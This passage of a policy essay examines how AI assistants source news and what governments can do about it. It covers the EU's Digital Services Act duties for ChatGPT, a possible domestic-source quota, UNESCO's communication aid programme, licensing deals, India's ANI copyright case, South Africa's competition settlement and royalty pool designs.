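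Small countries can impose quotas of this kind because broadcasters need a local licence and inspectors can visit cinemas. ChatGPT needs no local licence or premises in most countries where people use it. Trade agreements are another obstacle to such quotas, as South Korea found.

### What the EU requires of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classifies it as a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

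A company whose service is designated under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) must assess the risks that the service creates for society, reduce them, pay for independent audits and publish reports. One of the listed risks is harm to media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI should therefore examine how its choice of sources affects whether people see particular publishers. They have some stake in the decision because they proposed classifying ChatGPT as a search engine in 2023, but the law does name media pluralism. The Commission can fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

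The law also lets researchers vetted by regulators ask OpenAI for internal data to study these risks. Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, is already using the right to request internal data to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take visitors away from news sites. Researchers might also learn from internal data which pages an assistant retrieved but left out of its answer, which they cannot find out by asking it questions.

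The law does not settle whether the duties cover all of ChatGPT or only its search function. The Commission counted only users of the search function, but ChatGPT often answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the rest of the service may count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If OpenAI could limit its assessment to searches, it could leave out the answers that come only from training data, which are the least likely to name a source.

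The EU's AI Act requires developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the main websites they collected it from. Since 2020, Germany has required search engines and similar services with more than a million monthly users there to explain how they select and rank content, and has forbidden them to disadvantage journalism systematically without good reason. Neither law requires an assistant to name its sources in the text of an answer. Doing so would probably help readers more than a yearly report and, judging by the Canadian tests, would cost the companies little.

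### Whether a domestic-source duty could work

None of these laws sets a minimum share of domestic sources, but a government could set one. Peru, for example, could require that Peruvian sources make up at least half, on average, of those an assistant uses to answer Peruvians' questions about Peru. Its regulator could estimate the average share to within about three percentage points by asking the assistant 1,000 questions from a phone in Peru.

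Choosing the questions would be harder. Kerche and colleagues had to discard nearly half of their initial 3,600 events because the database had assigned them to the wrong country. A company that sorted questions automatically would make many similar mistakes, and it could choose a sorting method that raised its score.

Then someone has to list the Peruvian outlets. As with a local index, a ministry could leave out its critics, so it would probably be better for a university or press council to publish the list and allow appeals. Even then, a company could comply by writing an answer from American newspapers and adding links to Peruvian ones at the end. Few readers would notice, because few click the links. Britain's quota quickies met the letter of the law in much the same way.

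The right level would also vary by country. Kerche and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Google News front page, where domestic outlets supplied 88.9 per cent of the items in Brazil, 78.3 per cent in Mexico and 63 per cent in Colombia. These figures show that Google can present mostly domestic news when it designs a product that way, and that a level that suits Brazil might be too high for Haiti. They are not directly comparable with the search results, because a front page collects the day's main stories, while the Oxford questions included obscure ones.

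A higher share of domestic sources could also make answers worse. In a test with recent news in five languages, models answered 61.6 per cent of specific questions correctly when researchers translated the documents into English, and 57.6 per cent without translation. The gap is small and newer models may have closed it, but it could well be larger for Quechua or Haitian Creole. A regulator should therefore measure accuracy alongside the share of domestic sources, and expect some loss of accuracy in the short term.

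A duty to publish the figures avoids most of these problems. The law could require the company behind each large assistant to report the assistant's domestic source share and effective number of outlets for every country with more than, say, a million users, using a method that outsiders can repeat. A company could still choose a flattering sample of questions, but a university could test the assistant with its own. Editors and governments would then have evidence to take to OpenAI, and users could compare assistants. The rule would be weaker than a quota, because a company could publish a poor figure every year and change nothing.

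The EU could impose such a duty on OpenAI, and Brazil or India probably could too. Smaller countries have some reason to doubt that a company would report for everyone once it had built the system for Europe. When Italy ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to other assistants, Meta exempted users in Italy and went ahead with the ban elsewhere. The EU's right to data is similarly limited to research into risks in the EU. A researcher in Lima could use this right to ask OpenAI for data on how ChatGPT treats Spanish newspapers, but not on how it treats Peruvian ones for readers in Peru.

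## Aid to weaker producers and payment for their work

If AI companies had to publish what share of their assistants' sources are domestic, the figures might show how seldom the assistants use a radio station in the Peruvian highlands. The station would still need money to pay its reporters. Governments and companies can give small producers like this aid or pay for their work. UNESCO began giving aid to newsrooms in the early 1980s, and publishers are now demanding payment from AI companies.

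### The aid programme of 1980

American diplomats came up with the idea of an aid programme, hoping that equipment and training would draw poorer countries away from the fight over news content. At their urging, UNESCO's 1978 conference asked M'Bow to plan one. Governments negotiated the terms in Paris in April 1980 and created the International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC) at Belgrade that autumn.

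*The IPDC* (1983), by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank that opposed the programme, describes the bargain. Western governments would pay for technology and training, and in return the Global South would stop attacking Western media at UNESCO. Both sides then fought over who would control the money. Western governments expected to lose votes in the programme's 35-member council, so they insisted that it decide by consensus. They won this, but the rules still allowed majority voting as a fallback. The United States therefore put nothing into the Special Account, the common pool for donations. It gave $100,000 in bilateral aid and $350,000 in funds-in-trust, which a donor sets aside for particular projects.

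Mustapha Masmoudi, the Tunisian who had argued for the new order in the MacBride Commission, said the programme needed $250 million to start and eventually $15 billion to $20 billion. By early 1983 its members had pledged or paid about $4 million.

### What a grant bought

The Heritage Foundation counted 33 projects that had shared $1.6 million by then. That is about $48,500 each, but its paper gives the average as $35,000 to $40,000, so at least one of these figures is wrong. UNESCO's later totals cover much longer periods and cannot be used to check the count, but they show that the grants stayed small.

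| Period | Money | Projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 1982, by the Heritage Foundation's count | $1.6 million | 33 | about $48,500 |
| 1980 to 2005, all funds | over $90 million | over 1,000 | roughly $90,000 |
| 2011 to 2017, annual grants only | $7.5 million | 482 | about $15,500 |

The middle row comes from the programme's own account, reprinted in *International Programme for the Development of Communication* (2005). Its average is high, probably because it includes funds-in-trust, which paid for some much larger projects. The last row uses the tables in UNESCO's *Evaluation of the International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC)* (2018). The evaluation gives an average grant of $19,200, which its tables do not support. On any of these figures, the annual grants were worth far less in 2017 than in 1982, even before adjusting for inflation.

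Some of the first grants went to the kinds of news agencies the reformers wanted. The Pan-African News Agency got $125,000 for training and for planning five regional news pools. An Asian and Pacific news network got $75,000, a news agency project in Tanzania got $40,000, and a radio project in Guinea-Bissau got $20,000. A study of news exchange by satellite among 29 countries got $100,000.

In later years the annual grants excluded much of what a newsroom needs. UNESCO's evaluation lists maintenance, institutional costs, media productions and websites among the exclusions. A grant could pay for a reporter's training but not for the reporter's salary or phone bill. According to CIMA, an American centre that studies aid to the media, no country could receive more than one of the small grants a year, though the poorest countries could later submit two proposals.

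The money was also small compared with the cost of competing. Samarajiwa thought a worldwide agency would need at least $50 million to $60 million to start. The programme's income over its first 25 years might have launched one such agency and covered a few years of its losses, but UNESCO spread it over 135 countries. In one round in March 2011, the programme divided $2.3 million among 93 projects in 65 countries, according to Globalnyt (2011).

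Outside evaluations of the programme have been fairly positive. In 2018 evaluators credited it with work that led to a UN plan on the safety of journalists, and with helping to reform media laws. They also found its running costs high relative to the money it distributed. UNESCO (2026), the latest external evaluation, reports that the programme has received $14.8 million from 23 donors since 2018, or about $2.1 million a year. In 2024 it approved 39 of 117 proposals. The evaluators found gains in skills and knowledge but had more trouble finding lasting change, and many projects shrank when the grant ended. None of this evidence concerns who supplied the world's news.

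### Whether aid took the place of reform

Critics on the right complained that the programme paid for state media. The Heritage Foundation objected to a $45,000 grant for a press serving southern African liberation movements, and to news pools based in Libya and Zambia. Its stronger point was that private broadcasters had to send their requests through the national body that dealt with UNESCO, which in most poor countries was part of the government or close to it. A minister could therefore stop an independent station's application before it reached UNESCO.

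The reformers complained that there was too little money and that donors controlled too much of it. M'Bow said bilateral aid reflected the "preoccupations of the donors" more than what the recipients wanted. A 1992 article, *The International Programme for the Development of Communication*, concluded that the programme quickly fell short of expectations and that governments had largely ignored it since the mid-1980s.

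A more serious accusation is that Western governments offered training to prevent reform of the news market's structure, and that the Global South accepted aid in its place. The timing gives this some support, since UNESCO passed little on the subject after 1980 apart from resolutions about the aid programme.

I doubt that the argument that aid displaced reform explains much. The reformers kept pressing after they had the aid programme. The UNESCO meeting that discussed identity cards for journalists took place in February 1981, a few months after Belgrade, and the Heritage Foundation's main grievance was that the attacks had continued. Four million dollars among all the poorer countries was too little to buy anyone's silence. There was also little reform for aid to displace, because the Belgrade resolution already required nothing of AP or Reuters. A narrower version of the argument seems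 right to me. The programme avoided the obstacles to starting a news agency, such as telex tariffs and the low prices of established services. Spending the same money on cheaper lines for regional agencies might have done more than spending it on a thousand small projects.

### Aid for AI

Proposals for AI aid also set large targets. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali called for an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a global fund of $3 billion to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. Both figures are goals, like Masmoudi's $250 million. Current AI, a foundation that France and several companies and charities launched in February 2025, started with commitments of $400 million and hopes to reach $2.5 billion in five years.

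It is much harder to find out what anyone has paid. The Indian government's revised budgets for the first two years of the IndiaAI Mission came to less than a tenth of the approved total. Google said in July 2025 that it had committed $37 million to AI in Africa, including $3 million for work on African languages.

Some of this aid also comes as computing credits. Latam-GPT was first trained on Amazon's cloud. According to TeleSemana, Microsoft promised the project $250,000 in credits in October 2026, but they can be spent only on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud. The credits cost Microsoft less than their face value and give the project a reason to stay on Azure. Aid agencies call this tied aid, and the funds-in-trust at UNESCO resembled it a little. Credits can still be very useful to a university with no chips of its own, but they end, as the training grants of the 1980s did, and the model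 then needs somewhere to run.

Companies also give money directly to newsrooms. Google supports South Africa's Digital News Transformation Fund. *Independent newsrooms build digital audiences as transformation fund gains momentum* (2026), an article the fund paid for in the Mail & Guardian, reports that the fund has given R10.5 million to 21 small newsrooms. That averages R500,000 each, or about $29,000, which is between the sizes of UNESCO's early and later grants. The article also reports that the newsrooms gained readers online, but the fund had reason to pick the successes.

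### What agencies paid for local news

News agencies both sold news in poor countries and bought it there, and they paid little for what they bought. Brennan's figures allow a rough comparison for Tanzania, where Reuters paid its correspondents and freelances a total of about £2,100 a year in 1968, less than half the lowest price it typically charged an African government for its service.

Reuters had other costs, and reports from Tanzania had few buyers. The more important difference was what producers got in return. AP's member newspapers in the United States had to give the agency their local news, but they received its whole service and owned the agency together. A freelance in Dar es Salaam got a fee for each item and had no share in what Reuters earned from it.

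AI companies copied small publishers' articles from the web for training and have so far not paid most of these publishers. *Saving the Diversity of Media in the Age of AI* (Steinberg, 2025) notes that some large publishers can sue or strike a deal, while smaller ones, especially in the Global South, often lack the resources to do either.

### Who has a licensing deal

An AI company may pay for a licence to train a model on a publisher's archive, or to retrieve and display new articles in its answers. The second use matters more for news because it recurs every day.

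Three of the big four agencies have sold content to AI companies. AP signed with OpenAI in 2023 and with Google in 2025, Reuters with Meta in 2024, and AFP with Mistral in 2025. Large publishers have also signed with OpenAI, including Axel Springer, *Le Monde*, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and News Corp. News Corp's deal is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. At that rate, the deal brings in about as much in two weeks as UNESCO's programme receives in a year.

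Very few of the news companies selling their work to AI developers are in the Global South. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had announced agreements with around twenty news companies, nearly all of them American or European. The closest to a Global South partner was the Spanish group Prisa, which also owns radio stations in Latin America. That December, Google included Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil, Infobae in Argentina, Kompas in Indonesia and the Times of India in a pilot scheme for AI features in Google News. It also arranged for its Gemini app to use news from Brazil's Estadão and Indonesia's state agency Antara. All six are among the biggest news organisations in their countries, and none is African.

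### Whether a licence brings more citations

The best test so far is a 2026 study by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, of the outlets behind AI answers about the news. Digital Watch's *AI news needs 'nutrition labels', UK think tank says* reports that some assistants relied heavily on outlets with licences, such as the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times*. The BBC, which restricts AI companies from copying its site, appeared far less often. The *Guardian* appeared in more than half of ChatGPT's answers.

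The IPPR's result fits the idea that companies favour publishers they pay, but other explanations are possible. The *Guardian* has no paywall and publishes a great deal in English, so it would probably do well without a deal. The *Financial Times* is better evidence, because most of its articles are behind a paywall and an assistant without a licence would struggle to use them. The BBC's absence shows the effect of blocking rather than payment. Comparing the same outlets before and after they signed would be a stronger test.

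If licences do bring citations, they could make answers less varied. An AI company has little reason to negotiate with a thousand small newspapers when a few agencies and national titles cover most questions. The IPPR feared that local and smaller publishers would lose out. It proposed public money for local and investigative reporting, labels that show which sources an answer used, and a licensing system through which publishers could negotiate with technology companies.

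A publisher without a deal can try to withhold its work, usually through robots.txt, a file that asks automated programs to stay away from some or all of a site. Davis (2026), in *‘Extraction without compensation’*, reports that fewer than a third of the 263 South African news sites studied explicitly blocked AI crawlers. Some of the rest may not have known how. Others faced a dilemma, because a site that blocks the crawlers may vanish from the answers its readers now see. The BBC can withstand that, but a small paper in Limpopo would probably lose visitors without gaining a buyer for its work.

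### India's court and India's committee

Asian News International (ANI), one of India's largest news agencies, sued OpenAI in 2024. It accuses OpenAI of copying its reports without permission to train and run ChatGPT, and of reproducing them in answers. Reuters, one of the big four agencies, owns about a quarter of ANI.

On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to grant ANI a temporary injunction against OpenAI. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge took the preliminary view that training on ANI's reports fell within an exception in Indian copyright law. He reasoned that developing a model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources, and that an injunction would hurt Indian developers and millions of people who use ChatGPT for free. IP Helpdesk's *Delhi High Court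 Rules on ANI’s Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the ruling concerns only the temporary injunction, so ANI could still win at trial.

ANI appealed. It argues that Indian law lists exceptions to copyright and lacks the broader American doctrine of fair use, and that no listed exception allows commercial copying on this scale. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports that two judges told OpenAI in September to respond and scheduled the next hearing for 5 December.

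The ruling puts aid to weaker producers in conflict with payment for their work. Free training data helps Sarvam as well as OpenAI, so the judge protected India's own models partly at the expense of its news agency.

A government committee had proposed a way round this in December 2025. Developers would get a compulsory licence, which copyright owners could not refuse, to train on every copyrighted work they can lawfully access. In exchange, they would pay a share of their worldwide revenue to a new collecting body, which would pay anyone who registered their works. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, a law firm's summary, adds that a government-appointed committee would set the rate, that courts could review it, and that developers already earning money from models trained on copyrighted works would owe royalties for past training.

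Because payment depends on revenue, a new Indian company would owe little. At an illustrative rate of 1 per cent, Sarvam would have paid about ₹45 lakh (roughly $50,000) on its revenue for the last reported year. But basing payment on worldwide revenue is a problem if many countries do it. Fifty countries that each took 1 per cent of a company's global revenue would together take half of it.

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked that AI developers be allowed to train on works for free unless the owners opt out. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) objects that the proposal would pay only copyright owners, when the whole supply of public information needs support. A freelance who sells a report outright to an agency would probably get nothing, much like the Tanzanian freelances of 1968. The proposal also covers only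 training. A second paper, on what AI systems produce, was due in February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had not prepared it.

### South Africa's settlement

South Africa used competition law, with its Competition Commission spending two years on an inquiry into how search engines, social media and AI companies affect the news business. Its provisional findings, summarised in Press Council's *Commission seeks ‘win-win solutions’ for news market* (2025), put Google's yearly benefit from South African news at R800 million and the value of the visitors it sent to news sites at R200 million. The inquiry estimated that Google was getting R300 million to R400 million a year too much. It also found that Google's search favoured foreign news sources over South African ones,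 which is close to the old complaint about the news agencies.

The provisional report recommended that Google pay up to R500 million a year for up to five years (Bloomberg Law, *South Africa Penalizes Google, Meta for Antitrust Moves*, 2025). In November 2025 the commission settled for a package worth R688 million ($40 million) from Google and YouTube (Reuters, *What are the key remedies in South Africa's antitrust probe involving Google?*, 2025). This is 28 per cent of the provisional maximum of R2.5 billion. Markovitz (2025), in *A Pragmatic Win, Not a Structural Fix*, sees enforceable benefits for newsrooms but also limits to what one regulator in the Global South can do against worldwide platforms.

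AI companies gave up less. The social network X and its sister company xAI, which makes Grok, appealed against the remedies but dropped their appeals in November 2026 without having to pay publishers anything, according to TechCentral's *X and xAI escape a payout in South Africa's media inquiry* (2026). X will support and train publishers for two years instead of three, and xAI will teach them how to manage AI companies' access to their work. *X talks its way out of tougher CompCom remedies* (Mawson, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought X had been able to "run rings" around the commission. The training may help publishers who don't know how to block crawlers, but not those who know how and cannot afford to.

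### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024. It would require developers to disclose the protected works they used, let owners forbid that use, and make companies pay for works used in commercial systems. The Senate's text limits payment to owners who live in Brazil or in countries that offer Brazilians similar protection. The United States has no such payment scheme, so AP might get nothing. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, where technology companies fought the copyright rules, and it was still there at the beginning of 2026.

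Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in August 2025 and later joined Google's pilot, so it was in court with one AI company while selling to another. Few other Brazilian newspapers have the money to sue an AI company or are large enough to sell to one.

A law that makes companies pay for news gives them a reason to stop using it. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since 2023 to avoid paying under such a law. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. An AI company could likewise drop a country's newspapers from its assistant's answers, which would lower the share of domestic sources. A compulsory licence on training avoids part of this problem, because the company owes the money whichever outlets its assistant later cites.

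### How a royalty pool would split

Suppose a country takes 1 per cent of $1 billion in AI revenue and shares the resulting $10 million among news outlets in proportion to how often AI assistants use their work. If assistants draw on the outlets a billion times a year, each use earns one cent. A foreign agency with 200 million uses gets $2 million, while a local paper with 200,000 uses gets $2,000, which might pay one reporter for a few months.

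The table compares this rule with two others. Under the second, the collecting body shares a fifth of the pool equally among 1,000 registered outlets and the rest by use. Under the third, it pays outlets according to how many of the country's 20,000 journalists they employ, regardless of use, as Canada does with Google's money. The agency employs 100 of these journalists and the paper employs eight.

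| Rule | Foreign agency | Local paper | Agency's payment as a multiple of the paper's |
|---|---|---|---|
| By use | $2,000,000 | $2,000 | 1,000 |
| One-fifth equally, the rest by use | $1,602,000 | $3,600 | 445 |
| By journalists in the country | $50,000 | $4,000 | 12.5 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold for any pool of this kind, because payment by use rewards the outlets that the search index already favours. When Kerche and colleagues tested Perplexity in Latin America, only about 30 per cent of the outlets it returned to local users were domestic. A pool that paid domestic and foreign outlets in proportion to those results would have sent about 70 per cent of its money abroad. Reprints make this worse, because a Lima newspaper that carries an AFP dispatch may have to pass the royalty on to the agency in Paris.

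A reciprocity rule like Brazil's would keep more of the money at home, though mostly for the largest domestic titles. Payment by headcount helps small newsrooms most and rewards them for hiring, but someone has to decide each year who counts as a journalist, a decision the MacBride Commission wanted to keep away from governments. Canada leaves that decision to a non-profit body that news organisations set up, but in a country where the state owns most newspapers, such a body would answer to the state.
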